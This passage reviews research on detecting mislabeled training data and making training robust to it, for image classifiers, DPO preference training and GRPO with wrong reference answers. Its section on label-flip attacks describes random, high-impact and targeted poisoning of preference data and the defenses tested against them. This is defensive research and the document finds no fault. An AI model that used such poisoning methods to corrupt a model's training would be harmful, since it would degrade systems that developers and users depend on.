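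Pleiss and colleagues tested AUM on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet with uniformly random wrong labels. At high noise rates, it identified the wrong labels with at least 90% precision and recall. Wrong labels were harder to identify at low noise rates on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have more classes. With 40% noise on CIFAR-10, removing the flagged images cut the test error from 43.3% to 12.5%, close to the 9.7% from training on only the correctly labeled images.

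A fixed cutoff at zero would have worked badly, because with 40% noise on CIFAR-100, up to 40% of the correctly labeled images had a negative AUM. This is why the method needs the extra class. The extra class resembles mislabeled data because nothing else in the training set supports its labels, so the network can fit them only by memorizing them. But the network also has to memorize a correctly labeled example that is the only one of its kind. Pleiss and colleagues show that high-loss dogs in CIFAR-10 have positive AUMs on average, but an unusual dog still resembles other dogs, whereas the network may confuse a waterbird photographed on land with the many landbirds photographed there.

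On the original CIFAR-100 labels, removing 13% of the images lowered the test error by 1.2 points, which is good evidence that those images did more harm than good on average. But average error does not show whether some rare kind of image became harder to recognize.

### Entropy and agreement with the label

Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is. It is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class and highest when all classes are equally likely. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, found that entropy fell steadily for correctly labeled medical images but stayed high for mislabeled ones. It stayed high for some hard correct images too, so they added a sign:

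S_t = H_t if the prediction matches the label, and −H_t if it does not, where H_t = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

A strongly negative sum of S_t over all epochs suggests a wrong label. On skin-lesion images with 10% noise, including the sign raised the F1 score from 35.3% for entropy alone to 47.8%.

The table compares the signed score with AUM, in percentages. Confusion-based noise is more likely to change a label to a class that a trained classifier confuses with the original class. The last two datasets have real labeling errors. One has labels derived from radiology reports, and Li and colleagues checked those labels against a vote of five radiologists. The other has CIFAR-100 labels from human annotators.

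| Dataset | Label errors | AUM, F1 | Signed entropy, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC (skin lesions) | Random, 10% | 48.7 | 50.4 |
| ISIC | Confusion-based, 10% | 43.0 | 47.8 |
| DeepDRiD (retinas) | Random, 10% | 39.7 | 45.2 |
| DeepDRiD | Confusion-based, 10% | 41.4 | 46.6 |
| PANDA (prostate tissue) | Random, 10% | 65.2 | 72.6 |
| PANDA | Confusion-based, 10% | 61.3 | 73.2 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | From reports | 80.3 | 83.6 |
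| CIFAR-100N (photographs) | Human annotators | 74.5 | 81.4 |

The signed score does best in every row, and the results on real errors are encouraging. But an F1 score near 50% means many false alarms, missed errors, or both. The method also scores best at 50% noise, and the noise in a carefully labeled dataset is closer to 10% than to 50%.

Oddly, the formula gives less weight to a confident contradiction than to a hesitant one, because confident predictions have low entropy. In a task with two classes, a model that gives the recorded label a probability of 40% contributes −0.67 (using natural logarithms), while one that gives it 3% contributes only −0.13. The biased toxicity classifier gave the recorded label a probability of 3% for both the friendly comment about religion and the mislabeled thank-you note, so the two would get the same score in that epoch, and only a difference at some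 other point in training could separate them.

### Influence scores

GSR uses influence scores, which, unlike AUM and entropy, measure an example's effect on other examples. In principle, they can therefore distinguish useful rare examples from harmful errors. *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) used such scores to find wrong labels concentrated in one class.

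In one experiment, a small network was trained to tell handwritten fours from nines in MNIST after 20% of the nines had been relabeled as fours. Each training image was then scored by its average influence on the test images the network got wrong. A suitable threshold on this score caught almost 90% of the flipped labels and flagged only 0.40% of the other images. With about 1,190 flipped labels among 11,791 images, roughly 96% of the flagged images would be mislabeled.

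The method did much worse on chest X-rays. Jørgensen and colleagues changed 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, to negative. Scans with flipped labels tended to have higher scores, but so did many correctly labeled scans. For one misclassified test scan, only three of the ten training scans with the most harmful scores had flipped labels. Some of the ten had odd patterns or artifacts, which suggests that the scores also pick out unusual cases. The researchers computed influence from only the network's last layer, which they think may have made the scores less reliable.

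A training example can have a harmful influence score even when its label is correct. In unmodified MNIST, a network misread a four as a two, and the training images with harmful scores for that error were twos that looked similar to the four. Scores based on a single error can therefore make correct examples of a neighboring class look mislabeled. Averaging the scores over many trusted test cases reduces this problem if those cases include the rare kind of example.

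### Losses that stop penalizing bad fits

The signals so far judge examples after or during ordinary training. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, instead change the loss so that the model does not learn the wrong labels in the first place. If p is the probability that the model gives the recorded label, their two losses are

Blurry = −p^γ · log p

Piecewise-zero = 0 if p ≤ c, and −log p if p > c

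Piecewise-zero loss ignores an example when the model gives its label a probability p at or below a cutoff c. This is similar to DORO, but with a fixed limit on the loss instead of a fixed share of examples. With c = 0.04, it ignores any example with a cross-entropy loss of 3.2 or more. Training starts with one epoch of ordinary cross-entropy, because an untrained model gives low probabilities to correct labels too.

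Blurry loss goes further and pushes the model away from the recorded label when p is below e^(−1/γ) (13.5% at γ = 0.5), because lowering p then reduces the loss. In the ten-example case, the mislabeled note had a probability of 0.01 and the rare comment had 0.1, so Blurry loss would teach the model to reject both labels. Piecewise-zero loss with c = 0.04 would ignore the note and keep the comment. If the two examples' losses were swapped, it would, like DORO, ignore the comment and keep the note.

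Pellegrino and colleagues trained models with these losses, then used the models to detect label errors. The table gives F1 scores (%) for labels flipped uniformly at random. Confident learning compares each label with the prediction of a model that was not trained on that label. Focal loss, a mild tail-focused objective, multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − p)².

| Dataset and detection method | Noise | Cross-entropy | Focal | Blurry | Piecewise-zero |
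|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, confident learning | 10% | 96.9 | 96.0 | 97.9 | 97.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, confident learning | 10% | 82.4 | 83.1 | 82.6 | 81.8 |
| CIFAR-10, confident learning | 10% | 74.0 | 75.7 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| CIFAR-10, confident learning | 40% | 76.9 | 80.1 | 91.2 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-100, confident learning | 10% | 50.3 | 52.0 | 50.7 | 51.0 |
| CIFAR-100, confident learning | 40% | 71.2 | 71.8 | 80.0 | 80.1 |
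| CIFAR-100, AUM | 10% | 74.5 | – | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| CIFAR-100, AUM | 40% | 92.0 | – | 92.6 | 88.6 |

The two new losses help most when many labels are wrong. At 10% noise, focal loss does best on Fashion-MNIST and, with confident learning, on CIFAR-100, even though it gives more weight to badly fitted examples. Pellegrino and colleagues attribute this to fewer false alarms. They also tested the losses on human labeling errors in CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, with about 9% or 40% of labels wrong, and the two new losses ranked first and second each time.

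The comparison somewhat favors the new losses because Pellegrino and colleagues report the best γ and c for each dataset and noise rate but use recommended settings for the competing losses. The best γ on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.5 at 10% noise to 0.8 at 40%. At γ = 0.8, Blurry loss rejects every label to which the model assigns a probability below 29%, which could include most of the labels in a neglected group.

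### Two opposite accounts of training

How often a model's predictions change during training might be another way to separate hard examples from wrong labels, but recent papers disagree about which examples have the less stable predictions. According to Li and colleagues, who proposed signed entropy, a model usually disagrees with a wrong label throughout training, while its predictions for hard, correctly labeled examples are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *D2ACE*, instead assume that predictions for noisy examples flip often and predictions for hard ones stay wrong. Wang and colleagues made a similar assumption about erratic losses to explain why CreDRO tolerates label noise.

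D2ACE is a method for choosing which examples to train on when each can have several labels. It measures how hard an example is for a given label by

hardness = ℓ · (1 − f̄)

where ℓ is the loss and f̄ is a moving average that rises when the yes-or-no prediction changes from one epoch to the next. Suppose a mislabeled example has a loss of 4.6 and its prediction never changes, while a hard correct example has a loss of 2.3 and an f̄ of 0.5. This is the pattern that Li and colleagues describe, and the formula gives the mislabeled example a hardness of 4.6 and the correct one 1.15. D2ACE would then concentrate on the error. If its own assumption holds instead, signed entropy would tend to flag the hard correct examples, since the model keeps contradicting their labels.

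Part of the conflict arises because the two papers use "hard" differently. Li and colleagues mean examples that the model gets wrong at first and learns later, so the record of its predictions necessarily includes both right and wrong answers. Liu and colleagues are concerned with examples that the model still gets wrong late in training, which it necessarily gets wrong consistently. A neglected group is more like the second kind, which signed entropy is also more likely to mistake for mislabeled examples.

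The training conditions probably also matter. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model with a low learning rate, which makes it unlikely to memorize a wrong label that many similar images contradict. But in a network that is starting to memorize, each update on the mislabeled example pulls the prediction toward the wrong label, updates on similar examples pull it back, and the prediction may flip repeatedly. Once the network has memorized the label, the flipping stops and the example looks clean.

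Predictions also depend on the kind of label error. If the label of an obvious image is flipped at random, a model will consistently predict a different label, but its predictions for the ambiguous images that annotators tend to mislabel can change between epochs whether or not the label is right. Data with several labels per example make the pattern in D2ACE for hard cases more likely, because most labels don't apply to most examples and a model can predict "no" for a rare label in every epoch.

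Li and colleagues' account has the more direct support, because they compared images whose correct labels they knew. Liu and colleagues take their assumption from earlier work, including *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022). But that paper argues that the number of flips does not distinguish examples that are hard for different reasons. DIHCL, an older method that Liu and colleagues describe, counts flips as a sign that an example is hard. On current evidence, flips alone are a poor reason to discard an example or give it more weight.

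### Tests on rare correct examples

Most of these experiments compare wrong labels with examples that are merely difficult. Maini and colleagues are an exception, because they treat rare, complex and mislabeled examples as separate kinds. Their signal measures how quickly a network forgets an example:

1. Split the training data into two halves at random.
2. Train a network on the first half until it fits every label.
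3. Continue training on the second half only.
4. Record the epoch after which the network never again predicts the recorded label of each example in the first half.

The model should quickly forget a memorized wrong label, because the second half contains many similar examples with the right one. On CIFAR-10 with 10% random flips, a mislabeled image had a 94% chance of ranking as more suspicious than a correctly labeled one. For signals from ordinary training, the chance was between 58% and 90%. The method also worked on movie reviews with their original labels. The ten quickly forgotten sentences that the paper lists were all mislabeled, including "Lacks depth", which was labeled positive.

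To study rare examples, Maini and colleagues grouped the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 larger ones, each with five subclasses of 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images. The network learned the smaller subclasses later but did not forget them much sooner. In a separate simulation with only a few examples from each rare group, the network forgot mislabeled examples quickly and rare ones slowly. Rare examples can therefore be learned late, as mislabeled ones are, but forgotten more slowly.

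Both tests are easier than one on a dataset with neglected groups. In the CIFAR-100 test, even the smallest subclass had around 16 images in the second half to help the network retain it. The simulation included label errors only in common groups, not in rare ones. Maini and colleagues also prove that a linear model with more parameters than examples forgets the rare examples too if the second stage lasts long enough.

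The Waterbirds experiments with END and GSR were a harder test because the dataset's rare groups contradict a common pattern. AUM, signed entropy, and the Blurry and Piecewise-zero losses have no comparable results.

An experiment by Maini and colleagues suggests that early forgetting may not separate hard examples from wrong labels. They trained a network to tell horses from airplanes, and the images it forgot earliest included correctly labeled horses against the sky and airplanes against green backgrounds. The network had used the background as a shortcut, so training on the second half of the data quickly overrode what it had learned from these exceptions, as it would have for wrong labels. Deleting the earliest-forgotten images would have removed examples that could correct the shortcut, whereas a person looking at them would have seen at once that the labels were right.

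## Experiments on language models

Language models learn much of their behavior from judgments about their responses, and some of those judgments are wrong. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which an annotator preferred. It minimizes the following loss, which pushes the model to favor the preferred response more strongly than a frozen reference copy does:

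ℓ = −log σ(z), where z = β · [ log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − log(π(b)/π_ref(b)) ]

Here a is the preferred response and b the rejected one, π and π_ref are the probabilities that the model and the reference copy assign to a response, β is a scaling factor, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training usually starts with z = 0 for every pair, which gives a loss of 0.69. If the model comes to favor the response recorded as worse, z becomes negative and the loss rises, to 3.05 at z = −3. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of z, so a flipped preference acts like a wrong label in a two-class problem.

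### Two robust objectives with opposite weights

KLDPO and Dr. DPO are both "distributionally robust" versions of DPO, but they treat high-loss pairs in opposite ways. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, compared the two. Their implementation of KLDPO, which approximates the original, gives each pair the weight

min{ 10, e^((ℓ − ℓ̄)/0.05) }

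where ℓ̄ is the average loss in the batch. This is an exponential tilt with t = 20 and a cap. A pair whose loss is just 0.12 above average already reaches the cap, while one 0.12 below average gets a weight of about 0.1. The result is close to CVaR.

Dr. DPO weights each pair in proportion to e^(−ℓ/β′), where β′ sets how steeply the weight falls as the loss rises. At β′ = 1, the value used in this comparison, the weight before rescaling is σ(z), the probability the model assigns to the recorded preference. A pair with z = 2 gets a weight of 0.88, and a pair with z = −2 gets 0.12. This weighting is an exponential tilt with t = −1, so Dr. DPO is one of the methods that suppress outliers.

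### Flipped preferences on frozen embeddings

Yang and colleagues trained on 160,000 comparisons of Reddit responses and flipped the preference labels on 30% of them. A small frozen network turned each prompt and response into 384 numbers, and they trained only a weighted sum of those numbers, not a full language model.

They chose the flips in three ways. One was at random. A high-impact attack flipped the pairs whose two responses differed most in the 384 numbers. A targeted attack chose flips that would steer training opposite to the direction it takes on clean data. The table gives the KL divergence from the model that plain DPO learns without flips, so lower is better. The last row is the researchers' own method, which removes the pairs where a flip could do the most damage.

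| Method | No flips | Random | High-impact | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Impact trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |

KLDPO is already 0.089 away from the clean DPO model when every label is intact, despite looking stable. One likely reason is that a model can keep its highest losses down by keeping every z near zero. A model trained with an objective that concentrates on those losses may therefore learn little from any label, right or wrong. This helps against a strong attack but hurts otherwise. Under random flips, KLDPO ended more than twice as far from the clean model as plain DPO did.

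Dr. DPO did worse than plain DPO under all three kinds of flips, although it is the method that gives less weight to pairs with high loss. Yang and colleagues warn that a correct but difficult comparison can also have a high loss. A targeted attack makes this problem worse, because once the model starts to fit the flipped pairs, the correct pairs that oppose them have high losses. If the flipped pairs reach z = 2 and the correct pairs z = −2, Dr. DPO gives the flipped pairs more than seven times as much weight as the others.

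Impact trimming removes the 30% of pairs whose two responses have the largest difference in embeddings, without using the loss. In this simple model, flipping a pair changes its gradient by β times that difference, whatever the current parameters are, so the size of the difference shows in advance how much damage a flip could do. Trimming works almost perfectly against an attacker who flips exactly the pairs it removes. In the targeted attack, it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs and did slightly worse than doing nothing.

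Adding a penalty that keeps the parameters near their starting values lowered the figure for impact trimming under the targeted attack from 0.335 to 0.118. But the final parameters were 21.2 units from the clean solution, while the starting model was about 20.2 units away, so by that measure the defense did no better than skipping preference training. In smaller tests on three datasets with a 5% targeted attack, the penalty did more harm than the flipped labels.

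### Dr. DPO on a full language model

Dr. DPO does better in an experiment with a real language model. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Phi-3-mini, which has about 3.8 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback, a general dataset of preferences between responses. They switched preferences with probability 0.3 or 0.6. The table shows the percentage of the trained model's responses that beat the dataset's preferred responses, according to a reward model (a network that scores responses) and to GPT-4o-mini. DPO-PRO is the researchers' own method, shown at a middle setting.

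| Method | Reward model, no switching | 30% | 60% | GPT-4o-mini, no switching | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO | 31.3 | 27.7 | 23.2 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 29.0 |

With 30% of preferences switched, Dr. DPO leads plain DPO by 0.9 points on one measure and 2.7 on the other. With 60% switched, it falls slightly behind on both. Most preferences are then wrong, so the model tends to fit them, and Dr. DPO gives less weight to the correct minority. The gains at 30% are small, but they show that the poor results on frozen embeddings do not carry over directly to larger models.

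DPO-PRO keeps the pairs' weights fixed and lets the adversary change only the preferences. If a share q of annotators prefer the first response, the adversary can shift q by up to √(ρq(1 − q)), where ρ limits the size of the shift. With ρ = 0.1, it can shift an even split by 16 percentage points and a 90% majority by 9.5 points. This penalizes confidence on disputed pairs. If each pair has a single yes-or-no label, q is 0 or 1, so the adversary cannot change it and the method reduces to DPO.

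Kim and colleagues state that DPO-PRO beats the other methods on the reward-model measures at every noise level, but at 30% switching it trails both of them. They also object that ordinary DRO lets the adversary put weight on very unlikely prompts, which makes training too cautious. In safety training, however, that extra weight can be the reason to use DRO. DPO-PRO does not add it, so it offers no special protection against rare harmful requests.

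### Correcting for a known flip rate

If flips are random and their rate ε₀ is known, a debiased loss can cancel their average effect:

ℓ_debiased(z) = [ (1 − ε₀) · ℓ(z) − ε₀ · ℓ(−z) ] / (1 − 2ε₀)

Averaged over the random flips, the debiased loss equals the ordinary loss on the correct label. Since ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, the formula simplifies to ℓ(z) − ε₀z/(1 − 2ε₀). At ε₀ = 0.3, the second term is 0.75z, which adds a pull of 0.75 to every pair, however well the model fits it. Under plain DPO, a badly fitted pair with z = −3 has a pull of 0.95, about 20 times the 0.05 of a pair with z = 3. Under the debiased loss, the pulls are 1.70 and 0.80, so the badly fitted pair has only about twice the pull.

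Yang and colleagues gave the debiased loss the true flip rate. On frozen embeddings with 30% random flips, it came within 0.010 of the clean model, compared with 0.041 for plain DPO. Under the targeted attack, it ended at 1.079, the worst result of any method they tried, because deliberate flips, like mistakes that annotators share, do not cancel out.

### Judging each pair by the model's own preferences

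PLC-DPO and RW-DPO try to work out which individual pairs have the wrong label. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, sort pairs into three states: clean, flipped and tied. For each pair, the method does the following:

1. Subtract a running average from z and divide by a running standard deviation, which gives a standardized margin s.
2. Compute three weights that sum to one. A high s favors "clean", a low s favors "flipped", and an s near zero favors "tied".
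3. Mix three losses in these proportions: the ordinary loss, the loss with the responses swapped, and a loss that discourages a strong preference either way.
4. Blend the result with plain DPO, relying on the correction more when one state clearly dominates. Early in training, use plain DPO alone.

Because step 1 subtracts the average, a pair with a positive but below-average z gets a negative s, which counts as evidence of a flip even though the model's preference matches the label. This could easily happen to a correct pair of a rare kind that the model has only begun to learn.

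Cho and colleagues used PLC-DPO and Dr. DPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on data with 5% to 30% of preferences flipped. They compared the resulting models' answers with those of a DPO model trained on unflipped data. PLC-DPO won 66.9% of comparisons at 5% flips and 61.9% at 30%, while Dr. DPO fell from 51.3% to 33.8%. The test had only 80 prompts, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly 11 points, but the gap between the two methods at 30% flips is much larger, at 28 points.

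RW-DPO changes fewer pairs. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each pair a reliability weight w between 0 and 1 and model the probability of its recorded label as

w · σ(z) + (1 − w) · σ(−z)

The pair counts as it does in DPO when w = 1, has no influence when w = 0.5, and counts in reverse when w = 0. A penalty on −log w keeps w at exactly 1 unless the model's preference opposes the label strongly enough. Because the method does not subtract an average, a pair whose label matches the model's preference always keeps its full weight.

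Luo and colleagues used the same small model, 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons and randomly flipped labels. The table gives the win rate against DPO trained on unflipped labels, averaged over three runs. A reward model judged the responses to 2,000 prompts.

| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Debiased DPO, true rate known | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
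| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Both methods that correct individual pairs remain effective at every flip rate, and the differences between them are within the variation between runs. They seem to succeed without finding most of the errors. RW-DPO reduced the weight of only about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. When 30% of the pairs were flipped, about half of those it down-weighted were correct.

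PLC-DPO's corrections were no more accurate than chance in this test. At flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, exactly those shares of its corrections fell on flipped pairs. Cho and colleagues found better targeting in their own experiments, where a corrupted pair had a 73% chance of a higher "flipped" weight than an uncorrupted one at 20% corruption. Both methods beat DPO even without added label flips, which suggests that part of their benefit comes from softening the training signal in general.

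Having only one annotation per pair also limits what any such method can detect. Suppose people prefer the better response with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), and a label is as likely to be flipped as not. Luo and colleagues prove that even a test given the exact value of d is wrong about whether the label was flipped with probability at least 1/(1 + e^d). At d = 2, when 88% of people agree, the test is wrong at least 12% of the time. Identifying every flip among n pairs requires d to grow roughly as fast as log n. For 20,000 pairs, log n is about 9.9, and a d that large means 99.995% agreement on every pair.

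RW-DPO can also provably recover sufficiently clear flips in a linear model, provided that the initial model points in roughly the right direction. The proofs do not cover the settings in the language-model experiments. The condition on the initial model also matters for rare harms, because if the model wrongly prefers a dangerous answer when given an unusual request, RW-DPO may reduce the weight of the example that could correct it.

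This kind of failure would barely change average win rates. If a rare harm appears in 1% of test prompts, losing every one of those comparisons would lower a 54% win rate by only about half a point. A more direct test of tail-focused safety training would use a CVaR-style objective, flip labels among rare harmful prompts as well as common ones, and score the rare prompts separately.

### Difficult preference pairs

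Some high-loss preference pairs can make training worse even when their labels are correct. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the difficulty of each pair by its DPO loss under models trained on the other half of the data. They then trained four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On UltraFeedback, including the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% overall.

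To check whether these pairs were simply mislabeled, they sorted a smaller, higher-quality dataset by difficulty and flipped the labels of the hardest 40%. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs. This counts against the idea that most of the original labels were wrong, but a sizable minority could have been, because the test flipped all of them at once. If 30% of the hardest pairs were mislabeled, flipping every label would leave the other 70% wrong.

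A more selective test on UltraFeedback used a reward model to choose which labels to flip. The table shows the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for response length. Selective DPO, which Gao and colleagues propose, trains only on the easiest half of the pairs.

| Starting model | DPO | DPO with suspected errors flipped | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 15.1% | 15.4% | 27.1% |
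| Llama-3-8B | 18.2% | 19.1% | 24.9% |

Correcting suspected errors improved results by less than a point, while removing difficult pairs improved them by 7 to 12 points. The reward model surely missed some errors, but these could explain such a large gap only if it missed nearly all the harmful ones.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the hardest pairs are too difficult for the model to learn. They cite as evidence that larger models benefited from more of the difficult data. A model with 3 billion parameters did best with the easiest 64% of pairs, and one with 14 billion did best with 81%. If the hard pairs were all errors, a larger model would be unlikely to benefit from them.

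This complicates the choice between trimming and upweighting. Relabeling would remove the mislabeled pairs from the tail, but a small model might still gain nothing from upweighting the rest. Selective DPO, however, discards half the data, which could include nearly every example of a rare harm.

### Wrong reference answers in reinforcement learning

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace preferences with answers that a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, and an attempt earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then computes an advantage for each attempt:

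A_k = (r_k − average reward) / (standard deviation of rewards)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all attempts earn the same reward, each r_k equals the average and every advantage is zero, with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. The problem then contributes no gradient, except through a penalty that some versions add to keep the model near its starting point.

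A wrong reference answer therefore has little direct effect if the model never produces it, because every attempt earns zero. If one of eight attempts happens to match it, that attempt gets an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, including any that are correct. In general, if a share p of attempts earn the reward, the average size of the advantages is 2√(p(1 − p)), which is largest when half the attempts succeed and zero when all or none do. GRPO thus ignores the very hardest problems, much as DORO drops the highest losses, and it also cannot distinguish model errors from reference errors.

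Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, tested both kinds of wrong answer on 800 mathematics problems. The first kind were strings that the model was very unlikely to output. The second were wrong answers taken from the model's own attempts during training, which guaranteed that some attempts would match them and be rewarded. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Base, scored 24.8%.

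| Share of wrong reference answers | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the model almost never produces | 44.5% | 38.7% | 36.1% | 36.8% | 36.2% |
| Answers the model sometimes produces | 38.2% | 37.0% | 35.5% | 35.0% | 21.7% |

Wrong training answers that the model never produces still reduced accuracy, by 8 points as their share rose from 10% to 50%, because they waste attempts and leave fewer problems to learn from. When 30% to 70% of answers were wrong, they reduced accuracy on mathematics about as much as wrong answers that the model could reproduce. The difference was clearer on three benchmarks from other subjects, where the average score at 50% noise was 57.2% with answers the model never produces and 49.1% with answers it could reproduce. When 90% of answers were wrong in a way that the model could reproduce, training left it worse at mathematics than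 when it started.

Selecting low-loss examples, a standard remedy for noisy labels, cut average mathematics accuracy from 35.5% to 18.1% when half the references were replaced by answers that the model sometimes produced. In GRPO, a low loss often means that all attempts at a problem were right or all were wrong, so the selected problems provided little training signal.

Yang and colleagues had more success replacing a reference answer with the model's most common answer. Their method does this only if that answer has become steadily more frequent and was usually the most common one in earlier rounds. In the same test, it raised accuracy from 35.5% to 41.9%. The method relies on training on other problems to improve the model's answers to mislabeled ones. If the model is consistently wrong on a rare kind of problem, the method could replace a correct reference answer with the model's mistake.

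### Disputed evidence that noise does little harm

Several earlier studies found that reinforcement learning worked almost as well with wrong answers as with right ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trace one such result to a supposedly all-wrong training set in which at least 16% of the answers were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the reference listed only one, and in other cases the checking program failed to recognize the reference answer in a different format.

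After removing these, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems with wrong answers that the same model had generated. Accuracy was 8.5% to 10% lower than with clean data, and no better than when they rewarded the model only for putting its answer in a box. With half the answers wrong, five improved versions of GRPO did about as well as basic GRPO and scored more than 3% below training on clean data on one benchmark.

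Random numbers as reference answers did even more damage, pushing accuracy 6.7% to 27.8% below the starting model's. A model should seldom produce a particular random number, but when exactly one of the 16 attempts at a problem matches, that attempt gets an advantage of 3.9, and no problem in the set had a correct reference answer to counteract it. A reference that the model rarely matches can therefore do more harm than one it never matches.

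Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of real human errors, using 600 tasks that ask for a database query to answer a plain-language question. They checked every task by hand and corrected 372 (62%). Across five models, training on the original versions gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. This is stronger evidence about ordinary mistakes than the synthetic tests, because the original annotators made these errors.

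### Choosing the hardest problems

GRPO gives developers a reason to favor hard problems. As a model improves, it solves easy problems on every attempt and they stop contributing a gradient, while a problem it solves one time in eight still contributes one. But the success rate is a reliable measure of difficulty only if the reference answers are right, because a problem with a wrong reference answer looks hard even if the model solves it every time.

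Selection can therefore concentrate errors, as it did with the ImageNet classifiers. Suppose 2% of 10,000 reference answers are wrong, and a developer keeps the 1,000 problems with the lowest success rates. If those include 150 of the 200 problems with wrong answers, the error rate rises from 2% to 15%. Leaving out problems with a success rate of zero would remove the wrong answers that the model never matches but keep those it occasionally matches, which can do more harm.

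Training on hard problems could raise average scores even if some of their reference answers were wrong, because the useful problems could outweigh the faulty ones. Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each problem, then compared those with the answers that the dataset counted as wrong. A developer could use this more direct check on just the hardest problems before giving them extra weight.
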